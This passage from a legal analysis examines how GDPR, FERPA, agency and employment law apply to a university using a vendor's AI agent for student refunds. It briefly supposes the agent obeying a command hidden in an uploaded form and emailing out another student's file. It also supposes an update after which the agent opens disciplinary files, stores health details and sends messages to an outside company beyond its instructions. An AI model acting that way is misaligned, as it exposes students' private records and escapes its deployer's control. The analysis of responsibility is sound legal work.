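Arrangement A fails because the vendor updates its terms without notice. A vendor has to notify its customers directly of changes to its data processing terms and get their approval. Posting the new version on its website isn't enough. The vendor can write the terms itself, since the EDPB accepts standard terms in principle and a vendor could offer every customer a contract that satisfies Article 28. But a small customer's weak bargaining position doesn't excuse accepting unlawful terms, so if the vendor won't change them, the university has to find another vendor.

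The dated copies of its settings and prompts that the university keeps for its inventory can also serve as its documented instructions. The EDPB suggests keeping instructions with the contract and agreeing on a template for new ones. Neither a student's typed request nor a command hidden in an uploaded form is an instruction from the controller. If the AI agent obeys a hidden command and emails out another student's file, the disclosure is unauthorised, and a regulator would probably treat it as a security failure. The university and the vendor each have security duties. If the vendor thinks an instruction from the university is unlawful, it must tell the university immediately.

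The university can authorise each subcontractor individually or give a general authorisation. With individual authorisation, the university is taken to have refused if it doesn't reply within the agreed time. With a general authorisation, the vendor can go ahead unless the university objects, so the university needs enough time to respond. The vendor must notify the university of each new subcontractor, and a link to a list that changes from time to time isn't enough.

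When a student asks for a copy of her data, the university normally has a month to respond, and a delay by the vendor does not extend that deadline. The university must also report most data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of them. The EDPB therefore suggests that the contract set a deadline, in hours, for the vendor to report a breach to its customer.

**Deletion.** In another EDPB example, close to the university's position, a municipality that uses a standard cloud service for its schools must make sure that the provider follows its instructions on storage and deletion, whatever the standard service normally offers. AI agents complicate this because many have a long-term memory. The AEPD describes a customer-service agent that stores past complaints to improve its later responses, and questions whether it needs to remember who complained. The Madrid campus should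 likewise ask whether its agent needs to remember which students were ill or had money troubles, and make sure that deletion covers the agent's memory and logs as well as the main records.

The vendor may propose who audits it, but the university makes the final choice and can dispute the audit's scope and results. The university may have to pay for the audit, but the fee can't be so high that nobody would use the right to audit. For AI agents, the AEPD recommends checking more than paperwork when the effect on people is serious, for example by running tests and studying incidents that other customers have reported.

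### How far down the supply chain the university must check

The vendor may host its software with one company and get its model from another, and each may have its own subcontractors. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024* (2024), which the Danish data protection authority requested in July 2024, states that a controller must identify all of these companies, however low the risk. The university should have each company's name, address, contact person and a description of what it does ready at all times, and the vendor should supply this information without being asked.

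A student can demand to know who has received her data, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that she is normally entitled to the recipients' actual names. Providing those names is difficult when a platform sends each task to whichever model is cheapest at that moment. The platform's vendor would presumably have to name every company that might receive the text and log which one did.

How closely the university must examine these companies depends on the risk. Fewer checks are needed if the AI agent sees only course codes and dates than if it reads medical certificates. The university may rely on the vendor's information unless it seems incomplete or wrong. It has no general duty to collect every subcontract. However, the EDPB expects it to ask for a subcontract when there is reason for doubt, such as a data breach at the subcontractor, and to check a sample of subcontracts as part of its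 audits.

The university makes the final decision on each subcontractor, even when the vendor proposes one. The vendor is fully liable to the university if a subcontractor fails in its duties. The EDPB cautions that contract clauses alone cannot prove that anyone follows them, so a university that collects subcontracts but never tests the service has done only part of the work.

### When the vendor becomes a controller

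Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself becomes a controller for that processing. In an EDPB example, a marketing company receives a client's customer database to advertise to those customers, but also uses it to develop its own business. The company is a controller for the second use and has infringed the GDPR. It remains a processor for the advertising, because its role is determined separately for each use of the data.

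**Training.** The AEPD lists the retraining of language models among the purposes that may have nothing to do with the customer's own. It accepts that such a use may be lawful, but the controller has to watch for it. Much depends on the contract. If it forbids training and the vendor trains on students' messages anyway, Article 28(10) applies and the vendor is in breach. If the university has accepted terms that allow training, the vendor is probably still a controller for it, but the university has knowingly handed over the data. It then needs a legal ground of its own for doing so, and must tell students about the new use beforehand. (The US rule on direct control over student records sounds similar but has its own test.)

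The vendor's role is harder to classify when it studies how people use its product. The guidelines treat an email provider as a controller for the traffic and billing data it needs to run its service, but not for the contents of the messages. By analogy, the vendor could count the refunds it processes to send a bill. If it looks into why one of the university's refunds failed, it is still working for the university. If it reads thousands of students' complaints to design a product for other customers, it is pursuing its own purpose.

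Sometimes the vendor and the deployer are *joint controllers*, meaning that both take part in deciding why and how to process the data. The EDPB cites a case in which this was true of Facebook and the owner of a Facebook page. Facebook used data about the page's visitors to improve its advertising, and the owner received visitor statistics. If a vendor builds a dashboard that shows the university which students tend to complain, and does so partly to improve its own product, the two could also be joint controllers. A vendor that only receives payment for its services and has no purpose of its own for the data remains a processor.

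Suppose an update makes the university's refund AI agent start scoring students on how likely they are to drop out. If the university asked for the scores, it has added a purpose and remains the controller. If the vendor switched them on for every customer without asking, it has gone beyond the university's instructions and may have become a controller under Article 28(10). A university that notices the scores and begins to use them can hardly claim that the purpose was only the vendor's. It should either switch them off and record that it did so, or approve them properly and inform its students.

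### Fines for what a vendor does

The leading case on fines is *Case C‑683/21* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) about an app for people in quarantine. In March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the national public health centre to acquire a system for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. The centre's staff exchanged emails with a software company about the app, including the questions it would ask. The app's privacy policy named both organisations as controllers, and 3,802 people entered their data. The centre never bought the app because it lacked the funding. The Lithuanian regulator fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000, and the centre challenged the decision in court.

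In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), the CJEU held that an organisation that helps to decide the purposes and means of an app can be a controller even if it never handles the data, agrees to the launch or acquires the app. It is not a controller if it expressly objects before the app becomes available to the public. In this case, the centre did not ask the company to remove its name until 15 May, about six weeks after the launch.

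If a university helps a vendor design a pilot and dislikes the result, it should object in writing before students start to use the AI agent, rather than just let the project lapse. The Court also held that testing software with real personal data counts as processing, so a test of the refund desk should use invented student records.

A regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but the infringement may consist of what a processor did on its behalf. According to the CJEU, the controller escapes a fine for its processor's acts in three situations:

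- the processor used the data for its own purposes;
- it processed them in a way that was incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements the controller had set;
- it processed them in such a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented.

The first exception would protect the university if the vendor secretly trained a model on students' messages. The second could apply if the vendor kept bank details for six years after the university had told it to delete them within 30 days. If the university had never set a time limit, it would find the second exception hard to use, because the vendor would not have broken any arrangement. Precise instructions therefore keep the vendor in the role of processor and give the university a defence if the vendor ignores them.

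The outcome is less clear when the AI agent departs from its instructions and the vendor had no purpose of its own. If the agent opens medical notes against the instructions in its prompt, the university could argue that this was incompatible with its arrangements. A regulator could reply that the university was negligent in giving unpredictable software a credential for those notes. The regulator's argument seems stronger, at least where a narrower credential was available.

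Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads the judgment as allocating responsibility for AI, although the term does not appear in the judgment. This is a generous reading of the facts, since the app the Court describes mainly collected people's details and questionnaire answers. But the ruling depends on who decided the purposes and means of processing the data, so there is little reason to expect a different rule for more capable software.

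### Compensation for students

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement a right to compensation, including for distress and other non-financial harm. A controller involved in the unlawful processing is liable for the damage. A processor is liable only if it has broken a duty the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

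The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that defence narrowly in *GP/juris GmbH* (C-741/21, 2024). A German lawyer kept receiving marketing from juris, which runs a legal database, after he had objected to it. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might have failed to follow instructions. The Court held that a controller cannot avoid liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority made a mistake, because the controller must make sure that those people apply its instructions correctly. The lawyer still had to prove damage, since an infringement alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation. The Court also ruled that the criteria for setting fines can't be used to calculate compensation.

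If a clerk at the Madrid campus ignores the rules and sends a medical certificate to the wrong student, the university can't defend itself by pointing to the rules. The ruling doesn't directly cover an AI agent, because an agent is not a person acting under anyone's authority. Still, it would be odd if the university had a better defence when a program broke the rules than when a clerk did. The outcome is less certain if the vendor, as a separate company, ignored the university's instructions. The three exceptions in the Lithuanian case concern fines. A court considering compensation would have to decide whether the university had contributed to the damage in any way, for instance by failing to check the vendor.

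If the university and the vendor are both responsible, Article 82(4) of the European Union's regulation makes each liable to the student for the entire damage, and Article 82(5) lets whichever one pays in full recover the other's share. Suppose a court awards her €2,000 for the misdirected certificate and finds the vendor three-quarters responsible. She can collect the full amount from the university, which can then claim €1,500 from the vendor. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the university may be unable to recover that money.

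## US student-records law: whether the school has direct control

A student on the university's US campus has no comparable right to compensation, because only the federal government can enforce FERPA. The vendor's status still matters from the first day of the service, because it determines whether the university may share records with the vendor without each student's consent.

### Consent and education records

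The U.S. Department of Education's *34 CFR Part 99—Family Educational Rights and Privacy* requires signed and dated consent before a school discloses personally identifiable information from an education record. The consent must specify the records, the purpose and the recipient. Parents give consent for schoolchildren, but university students give their own, even at seventeen.

An education record is any record that relates directly to a student and is maintained by the university or a party acting for it. This covers much more than transcripts. If the vendor's log shows that a named student wanted a refund because she had depression, the log is probably an education record. She could ask to see it, and the university would have to get it from the vendor.

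FERPA covers the whole institution, including each of its components, so the Madrid campus is probably subject to FERPA as well as the GDPR.

The university could ask every student for consent, but some would refuse and staff would have to handle their refunds by hand. One exception to the consent requirement covers *directory information*, such as names, email addresses and enrolment status, if the university has publicly designated it as such. Students can opt out, and the exception doesn't cover what they owe or why they were ill. The university therefore needs the school-official exception for its refund desk.

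### The conditions for a contractor

The exception in §99.31(a)(1)(i)(B) is open to contractors, consultants, volunteers and other parties that do a school's work. The regulations define a party as an individual, agency, institution or organisation, so the vendor can be a school official but its software can't. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* lists four conditions for the outside party:

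- it performs a service for which the school would otherwise use employees;
- it is under the school's direct control with respect to the use and maintenance of education records;
- it uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and follows FERPA's limits on passing them on;
- it meets the criteria in the school's annual notice of FERPA rights for a school official with a legitimate educational interest.

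The refund desk easily meets the first condition, since clerks have always paid refunds. The U.S. Department of Education's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), the notice that introduced the contractor rule, explains that a school doesn't need staff who could do the work, so a district that has never employed a lawyer can still share records with outside counsel. But a school can't use the exception to give student ID numbers to an insurer that wants to offer students cheaper car insurance, because the insurer is selling a product, not doing the school's work.

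The third condition comes from §99.33(a), which limits how the vendor can use and share student records. If the vendor receives enrolment dates to calculate refunds, it can't use them to advertise summer courses. It also can't pass them to another company unless the university has authorised this and FERPA otherwise permits it.

### What "direct control" means

In 2008, the U.S. Department of Education proposed a rule that put a school's contractors under its direct control, without limiting what that control covered. Several commenters asked what direct control meant. The Department replied that a school shouldn't disclose records to an outside provider "unless it can control that party's maintenance, use, and redisclosure" of them. For example, a school could require a contractor to keep records in a particular way and show them to parents on request. The final rule requires direct control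 only over the contractor's use and maintenance of education records.

The test is therefore much narrower than control over the manner and means of work. The university doesn't have to direct the vendor's engineers or choose the model. The most important controls in its inventory are those that affect where records go: permissions, tools, logs, subcontractors and retraining.

The Department added that direct control isn't intended to make an independent contractor an employee under state or federal law. A university can therefore impose strict rules on student records without giving an injured student much help in arguing that the university employs the vendor.

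It is less clear whether a vendor covered by the exception is also the school's agent under agency law. The Department based the exception on FERPA's reference to "a person acting for" a school, and noted that two of the law's sponsors had spoken in 1974 of records kept by a school's "agents". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* likewise describes the exception as a way to designate a vendor as the school's agent. But acting on someone's behalf is only one of the four elements of agency in §1.01 of the Restatement, and a court would still look for the other three.

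One commenter proposed a different test, adapted from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law that includes rules on financial privacy. It would have required schools to take reasonable steps to choose contractors capable of safeguarding records, and to require those safeguards by contract. This test would have been looser in an important respect, because a vendor with excellent security could still have decided for itself what to do with the records. The Department rejected it on practical grounds, saying that schools would have needed a formal contract with every parent who volunteered.

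FERPA doesn't require a written contract, although the Department of Education recommended one to make a contractor's responsibilities clear. Schools that outsource email or other web services should state in the contract that the provider may use records, or let others see them, only as the school has specified.

Commenters also asked whether a school must monitor its contractor's operations, and how the rule affects subcontractors that host the data. The Department answered neither question directly. It wrote that schools have no specific duty to verify that a contractor has the resources to protect records, but that they must ensure the contractor handles records only as directed. Schools also don't have to log their disclosures to school officials, but a university without logs would struggle to show that the AI agent had opened only the records it was supposed to.

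### The 2014 guidance and the model terms

The Department's Privacy Technical Assistance Center published more detailed guidance in February 2014. *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* states that schools can usually establish direct control through a signed contract. A provider's online terms may sometimes be enough, if they contain all necessary provisions on access, use and protection of the data.

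The guidance also explains how a provider may reuse data, using the example of a school district that buys email and document software. The provider can't scan students' documents to show them clothing advertisements. It may use student data, even in identifiable form, to improve its delivery of the same software, such as by filtering spam. It may also develop new products from data without any direct or indirect identifiers, unless the contract forbids this.

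By analogy, the vendor could study the university's failed refunds to make its refund service more reliable. Using students' messages to train a model for other customers looks like a new purpose, so the vendor would first have to remove everything that could identify a student. That is difficult when a student has written three paragraphs about her car accident and her father's bankruptcy.

Clarke (2026), in *Logged In, Left Behind*, calls de-identification a loophole because researchers have repeatedly re-identified people in supposedly anonymous educational data. She describes the legal standard as little more than removing a set of direct identifiers, but the regulation requires a reasonable determination that nobody could identify the student, taking into account other available information. The risk of re-identification is still a good reason for the university to forbid training on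 students' messages altogether.

The Privacy Technical Assistance Center added a set of sample clauses in 2015 and revised them in March 2016. Its *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2015) recommends a promise that the provider won't change in any way how it collects, uses or shares data without advance notice and the school's consent. It warns against clauses that let the provider modify the agreement at any time, and even against a promise to notify the school only of "material" changes. According to the guidance, a promise to give notice is good, and a promise to seek consent is better.

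The model terms also bind subcontractors to the same limits and let the school obtain their names on request. They require the provider to return or destroy data at the school's direction. These are best practices, and according to the guidance, FERPA doesn't always require return or destruction. Omitting a clause is therefore evidence of weak control but doesn't automatically violate the law.

### The Agora letter

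In 2012, a parent complained about Agora Cyber Charter School, an online public school in Pennsylvania. To enrol her child, she had to accept the terms of K12 Inc., which ran the school's learning platform. Those terms let K12 and its affiliates use, modify and distribute whatever her child submitted, in any form and for any purpose.

The Department of Education replied in November 2017, finding that Agora had violated FERPA by making the parent waive her rights as a condition of enrolment (Barrett and Vance, *New US Dept of Ed Finding*). It rejected Agora's argument that she was free to choose another school. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Education guidance* (2018), the Department gave Agora 30 days to promise to stop disclosing records to contractors whose compulsory terms claimed such broad rights.

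The parent had also alleged that K12 didn't qualify as a school official. The Department found no violation, because in 2012 it had not yet issued its guidance on how to establish direct control. Barrett and Vance infer that the Department would probably hold schools to a higher standard from then on. This seems right, but the Department didn't apply that standard to K12's terms, so the letter doesn't show which terms would meet it.

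A university would risk the same problem if its students had to click "I agree" on the vendor's website before using a compulsory service. The university should check and accept the terms itself, and let students sign in with their university accounts.

### Terms that the vendor can change

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, argues that a vendor's power to change its own terms can defeat direct control. CDT's *Commercial Companies and FERPA's School Official Exception* describes privacy policies under which a vendor might not give notice when it launches a new service or adds a function to an existing one. Other policies let the vendor delete a school's content at any time without warning. If the vendor deleted a log that a student had asked to see, the university could hardly claim to control how the vendor maintained her records. CDT writes only that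 such clauses "may" defeat direct control, and it accepts notice of changes as an alternative to consent.

*Ask the FERPA Professors* (2026), from the US association of registrars and admissions officers (AACRAO), is less cautious. It advises that an institution lacks direct control because vendors change their online terms at any time without its approval. The 2014 guidance accepts online terms in some cases. Despite appearing to conflict, the two are compatible if the terms also stop the vendor from changing its use of data on its own. The university is unlikely to find such a promise under arrangement A.

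Standard terms have often fallen far short of giving schools direct control. The law professor Joel Reidenberg told a congressional committee that, in an early study of school districts' contracts for cloud services, fewer than 25% of the agreements specified why the district was disclosing student information, and fewer than 7% restricted the sale or marketing of that information. Many let the vendor change the terms without notice. The figures are old and cover schools rather than universities, but they are a good reason to read the terms before accepting them.

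### When the terms stay the same but the AI agent changes

An update to an AI agent can change what happens to student records even if the contract stays the same. Suppose the contract lets the vendor use records to process refunds. After an update, the agent starts doing three things nobody at the university asked for: it opens disciplinary files to find the reasons for late withdrawals, stores which students said they were ill, and sends messages in other languages to a translation company.

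There is a strong argument that the university has lost direct control. The 2008 explanation covers the maintenance, use and redisclosure of records, and all three have changed without the university's direction. A general instruction to process refunds can hardly be read as an instruction to open disciplinary files. The model terms support this view because they forbid changes in how a provider uses data as well as changes in the wording of the agreement. CDT's concern about new functions being added without notice also closely matches this kind of update.

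The vendor can answer that direct control is a power, which the university still has if it can order the vendor to reverse the update. If a counsellor from an outside firm opened the wrong file, the school would have a complaint against the firm but wouldn't necessarily have lost direct control over the firm's use of school records. The 2014 guidance also lets providers improve their services, which suggests that some changes need no approval.

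Neither the regulation nor the 2008 explanation states whether a school must approve each change in how software uses records, or only needs the power to stop it. The arguments differ for each of the three changes.

| What the update does | Aspect of control | For a loss of direct control | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens disciplinary files | Use | The university never told the vendor to use them | The university issued the credential and can narrow it |
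| Remembers who was ill | Maintenance | The university can't set a time limit for a memory it doesn't know about | The university can order deletion, if the contract gives it that right |
| Sends messages to a translation company | Redisclosure | Another company has student information without the university's authority | The company may be the vendor's own legal agent, and §99.33(a)(2) lets a recipient's agents use records for the original purpose |

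The vendor's position is weakest on the translation company, because the university never had a chance to object to the new recipient. On the other two changes, the vendor's argument works only if the university can find out what happened. A right to reverse an update is of little use if the university first learns of the update from a student's complaint a year later. Notice of changes and full logs therefore matter even on the reading that favours the vendor.

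Under arrangement B, pinning the whole AI agent, not just the model, would prevent most surprises of this kind. Under C, the university doesn't need the contractor exception for the AI agent, as long as the software sends no records to an outside company.

### Legitimate educational interest

A contractor that satisfies the direct-control condition may still see only the records in which it has a legitimate educational interest. The university's annual notice must specify who counts as a school official and what counts as such an interest. If the notice mentions only employees, the university should amend it before the vendor receives any records. If the notice defines a legitimate interest as needing a record to do one's job, the refund desk has an interest in enrolment dates and fees but probably not in disciplinary files.

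The university must also use reasonable methods to ensure that school officials can access only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. The methods can be physical, technological or administrative, but a school that relies only on an administrative policy must make sure the policy is effective. In 2008, a parent told the U.S. Department of Education that her district's software let every school official read the individual education plan of every child in special education. The Department replied that her example illustrated the need for adequate controls.

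An AI agent whose credential opens the entire student file has the same defect. An instruction to read only enrolment data is close to an administrative policy, and such instructions can fail, as the deletion at PocketOS shows. A narrower credential is a technological control that keeps working after an update. If the agent opens disciplinary files after an update because its credential was too broad, the university may have broken the access rule even if it never lost direct control.

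A university may show a student her own records, but it must first use reasonable methods to authenticate her. If someone asks about a student's balance from an unfamiliar email address, the AI agent should require a login before it answers.

### Federal guidance on AI

Clarke points out that the Department of Education has not significantly amended the FERPA regulations since 2011. In *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance* (January 2026), Langevine urged the department to issue binding guidance on AI systems in higher education and to make compliance a condition of funding.

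The Department published guidance on education technology that August, but it came from the office responsible for elementary and secondary schools (THE Journal, *Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Education Technology and Screen Time*, 2026). *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026) describes it as non-binding. The guidance suggests that schools ask what learning problem a tool solves and what evidence shows that it works, but these questions are of little use to a refund desk. The Department's annual letter on student privacy mentions outside technology, but this year it focused on a separate law about student surveys.

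Older guidance may also be withdrawn. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reported in early December 2026 that the administration had scrapped more than 100 of the Department's guidance documents. The regulation binds a university whether or not the guidance is still current, but a university that relies on the 2014 guidance or the model terms should check that they are current and keep dated copies.

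VKTR, a trade publication, argues that AI systems become harder to reconcile with FERPA as they become more autonomous and persistent. Persistence is a problem because the system's stored memory is another set of records for the university to control. Autonomy matters less if the system's permissions are narrow. An AI agent that acts on its own but can open only enrolment dates and fees may be easier to control than a simple chatbot whose vendor keeps every conversation.

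Some suppliers have accepted private rules in the meantime. Microsoft has agreed to a national teachers' union's rules for data contracts (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). Anthropic made a student-privacy agreement with teachers' unions in November, and one union president hopes its safeguards will eventually become law (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). These agreements suggest that large AI companies will negotiate about student data, but they don't interpret FERPA.

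### Enforcement without private lawsuits

A student can't sue the university under FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a former student sued a private university after one of its employees told state officials about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him. He sued under §1983, a federal statute that lets people sue over violations of their federal rights under state authority. The Supreme Court held that FERPA's disclosure rules create no personal rights enforceable under §1983. FERPA itself also gives no right to sue schools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act* (2021). A student may still have a claim under other law, such as for breach of contract.

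She can complain to the Department's Student Privacy Policy Office, which investigates and first gives the university time to comply voluntarily. FERPA compliance is a condition of federal funding, so the Secretary of Education may not fund an institution that doesn't comply, as the U.S. Department of Justice explained in its brief in *Gonzaga*. If the university still refuses, the Secretary's main sanctions under §99.67 (eCFR, *How does the Secretary enforce decisions?*) are withholding further payments, seeking a cease-and-desist order or ending the university's eligibility for funding.

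Losing eligibility would be disastrous for a university whose students depend on federal aid, but it is very unlikely. Clarke reports that, as of 2025, the Department had never imposed a financial penalty for a FERPA violation.

Federal enforcement has become more active in 2026. In February, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) told university presidents that it was investigating Tufts University and the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that handles enrolment data for colleges, over a study of student voting. More than 1,000 colleges and universities had taken part. The Department warned that any of them that used the study's 2026 data could risk a finding against it. The study relied on different FERPA exceptions, but the warning is relevant to anyone who assumes that a large, established data partner complies with FERPA.

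The Justice Department now reviews complaints and conducts investigations under the U.S. Department of Education's *Student Privacy Protection Partnership*, while the Department of Education makes the final decision. *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* (Walsh, 2026) describes how the government increasingly uses these laws against school policies on transgender students. A refund desk is therefore an unlikely first target, although a student's complaint could start an investigation.

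The sanction that most directly affects the vendor is a ban of at least five years on access to education records from the university that supplied the student information. It applies if the Student Privacy Policy Office finds that the vendor improperly passed that information on. A loss of direct control wouldn't by itself lead to the ban, but it might follow if the AI agent sent a message containing student information to an unauthorised translation company.

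The bar would also force the university to stop using the refund desk and any other product from the same vendor that reads student records, possibly in the middle of a term. If the responsible company hosted the model, the vendor would presumably have to move the university's AI agent to another host.

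## Which of the four tests a deployer can meet

The university could lose its vendor for five years over one improper disclosure, so it has good reason to seek as much control as possible. It can have the control it needs over student data without becoming liable for the vendor's careless engineers as an employer would be, because each test concerns control over something different.

### The tests side by side

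In the table, a vendor meets a test if it counts as the university's legal agent, its employee, its processor under a lawful contract, or a contractor under its direct control.

| Test | What the university must control | Right or exercise | If the vendor meets the test | If the vendor doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The relationship: power to instruct, assess and dismiss the vendor | A right is enough | Its authorised acts bind the university, and it owes the university loyalty and care | It owes mainly what the contract provides |
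| Respondeat superior | The manner and means of the work | A right is enough | The university is liable for its torts within the scope of the work, even without fault | The university avoids this ground of liability, but not others |
| Data protection law | Purposes and essential means | Depends on who actually decides | It may handle student data for the university's lawful purposes | Sharing the data may be unlawful, and regulators can impose fines |
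| FERPA | Use and maintenance of education records | A power that works in practice; unclear whether each change needs approval | It may see records without consent, if the other conditions hold | The university needs consent or another exception |

An unused right of control can count against the university under respondeat superior. Chang quotes a comment to §7.07 saying that all employers keep a right of control, "however infrequently exercised". If the contract lets the bursar send the vendor's engineers home, a student's lawyer can rely on that clause even if the bursar has never used it.

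Under the data tests, an unused right of control protects the university much less. The U.S. Department of Education wrote in 2008 that a school must ensure that outside parties use records only in "strict accordance" with its requirements. If the vendor's AI agent has been reading medical notes all term, the university's right to forbid their use is a poor defence.

### Verdicts for the three arrangements

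The verdicts for arrangement B assume a strong contract that lets the university direct the vendor's work, see full logs, and refuse new uses or recipients of student data, but gives the university no say over the vendor's staff.

| Test | A: vendor's standard terms | B: negotiated contract | C: university runs an open-weight model | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Arguable | Probably met | Not met; no vendor | Instructions: whether the vendor has to follow the university's |
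| Respondeat superior | Not met | Not met | Not met; no vendor | Authority over the vendor's staff |
| Data protection law | Not met | Met | Not needed | Subcontractors and tool access: whether the university can refuse a change |
| FERPA | Arguable, but probably not met | Met | Not needed | Logs and notice: whether the university can stop a misuse of records in time |

**Agency law.** Under A, one sentence in the vendor's terms could change the result. If the vendor promises to follow its customers' lawful instructions, the university has a right to instruct the vendor, not just a set of product features, and this removes the main doubt about control.

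**Respondeat superior.** The result is the same in every column because none of the twelve levers in the university's inventory gives it authority over the vendor's staff, so holding nearly all of them would not make it the employer of anyone at the vendor. The university's own staff remain its employees under all three arrangements.

Arrangement A fails the **data protection law** test because the vendor can add a recipient or a new use of the data without asking. Whether Arrangement B passes depends on someone at the university reading the notices about new subcontractors, since silence can count as approval.

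**FERPA.** Online terms can sometimes establish direct control, so a university might meet this test under A. But the university can't reliably tell what is happening to its records if the AI agent changes without notice and it sees only what the product displays. Full logs and advance notice largely solve this problem under B.

Under C, the university has no contractor to assess under either data test unless it connects the AI agent to an outside service. The university itself must still keep the records secure and limit who can see them.

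None of these results depends on whether the deployer keeps the model at one version. A university could meet both data tests with a model that changed every month, as long as the records, purpose and recipients stayed the same.

### Why the university should want to fail one test

Suppose the AI agent reads 4,000 students' enrolment records in a term. If the vendor isn't under the university's direct control and no other exception applies, the university has made 4,000 disclosures without consent and has been in breach since the first, even if every refund was correct and nobody complained.

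The employee test matters only when somebody commits a tort. If the vendor fails it, the university avoids one ground of liability, for mistakes by engineers it didn't choose and can't supervise. The university should therefore want the vendor to meet both data tests and fail the employee test.

The choice is less clear under agency law. The university benefits if the vendor is its legal agent, because the vendor then may not exploit what it learns from student records. But the university may have to reimburse the vendor's costs and may be liable for torts the vendor commits with authority. The additional burden is probably worth accepting, since the AI agent's promises to students can bind the university whether or not the vendor is a legal agent.

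The university should usually adopt a control that would protect records, even if it might slightly strengthen an argument that the vendor is an employee. Without the control, the university may be breaking the law every day, while the employment argument would matter only if a student were harmed and a court then accepted it.

### When the law requires the control

A student whose medical certificate went to a stranger might still try that argument. Her lawyer could show the court a contract that lets the university inspect the vendor's work and decide which records the vendor opens, how long it keeps them and which subcontractors it uses. The phrase "direct control" also sounds a lot like a description of employment.

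The Department of Education anticipated this in 2008, when it explained that direct control extends only to the service the school has outsourced and the records provided for that service, and said that it has no effect on the contractor's status. The explanation is helpful but not conclusive, because it concerns a federal regulation and doesn't bind a state court applying its own tort law.

The regulation's structure provides a better argument. A school's employees qualify as school officials under a separate paragraph, and only outsiders have to be under direct control. A clause that provides for direct control therefore suggests that the vendor is an outsider. EU law supports the same conclusion, since the EDPB treats a processor as an organisation separate from the controller.

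US courts have also refused to count control that a company exercises only because the law requires it. SIDA was an association of taxi owners with an exclusive state contract to serve Honolulu's airport. The National Labor Relations Board found that its drivers were employees and ordered it to bargain with their union, but Judge Gray (1975) declined to enforce the order in *Sida of Hawaii, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*. Several of SIDA's rules, including those on insurance and personal appearance, repeated what its commercial contracts and local ordinances required. Gray wrote that a company doesn't become an employer by copying a government's requirements into its own rules, and he found the terms taken from the airport contract consistent with the drivers being independent contractors.

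The case's treatment of the airport contract is useful to the university. SIDA chose to serve the airport, just as a university chooses to hire a vendor, but the requirements came with that choice. The case was fairly easy on its other facts, though, because the drivers bought their own cars, kept their fares and could work for competitors.

The same appeals court reached the opposite result for taxi drivers in Oakland. In *NLRB v. Friendly Cab Company*, Judge Callahan (2008) held that a ten-hour limit on daily leases did not count as control, because California's Vehicle Code required it. But Friendly Cab made drivers take a two-day class in addition to the one run by the city's police, and Callahan counted the extra training as a sign of employment. The company also told drivers how to accelerate and where to stop, and a manager fined one of them $50 for disagreeing with her. The most important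 fact was that drivers couldn't build their own businesses, because they had to take all calls through the company's system and couldn't give customers their own business cards.

Applied to the university's contract, these cases suggest three groups of clauses:

- Article 28 of the GDPR requires documented instructions, approval of subcontractors and a right to audit, so these clauses should count for little.
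- A pinned version and a refund-accuracy target go beyond what either data law requires, as the extra training did in Oakland. They could count, but only weakly, because they concern what the vendor delivers and leave its engineers free to decide how to work.
- A ban on selling to other universities would be riskier. FERPA and the GDPR restrict what the vendor does with student records, but neither prevents it from having other customers.

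Other decisions support the distinction. Wood LLP, a US law firm, describes a case in which drivers handed in daily trip sheets, which the company kept for city inspectors. The court didn't treat the sheets as evidence of the company's control. A university that demands logs so it can show a student her records is in a similar position. Troutman's *Another Reset of NLRB's Independent Contractor Test* reports that in *SuperShuttle* the labour board disregarded rules that a state-run airport had imposed on shuttle drivers. The board abandoned that decision's broader approach to contractors in 2023, so the two appeals court rulings are safer authority.

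### A contrary ruling from the UK

In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that control counts no less when the law requires it. The court had to decide whether Uber's London drivers were "workers", a status that carries some employment rights. Uber fixed the fares, logged drivers off for refusing too many trips and could drop them for low ratings. It argued that the court should give less weight to anything the licensing rules required. The court answered that if the law required Uber to exercise such control, that tended to show that Uber couldn't lawfully be what it claimed to be, merely a booking agent for drivers who contracted directly with passengers.

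This has some force, because a driver who has to obey an order is no freer when a statute requires the company to give it. But an order that every company must give to both employees and contractors can't help a court tell the two apart.

The university can also distinguish the case because FERPA and the GDPR expressly provide for outside contractors, whereas the licensing rules undermined Uber's account of its own business. The Florida District Court of Appeal (1988) made a comparable point about a home health agency, noting that the licensing statute provided for agencies that worked through independent contractors.

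In the UK, the ruling matters more for a self-employed consultant than for the vendor, because only an individual can be a worker. If a university tells the consultant which student files she may open and how to store them, a tribunal could give those controls full weight even though data protection law required them.

### The new US wage rule

The US Department of Labor has adopted the more lenient view for wage law. Under its final rule of 19 November 2026, complying with legal obligations isn't the kind of control that indicates employment, according to Randall (2026) in *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears*. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

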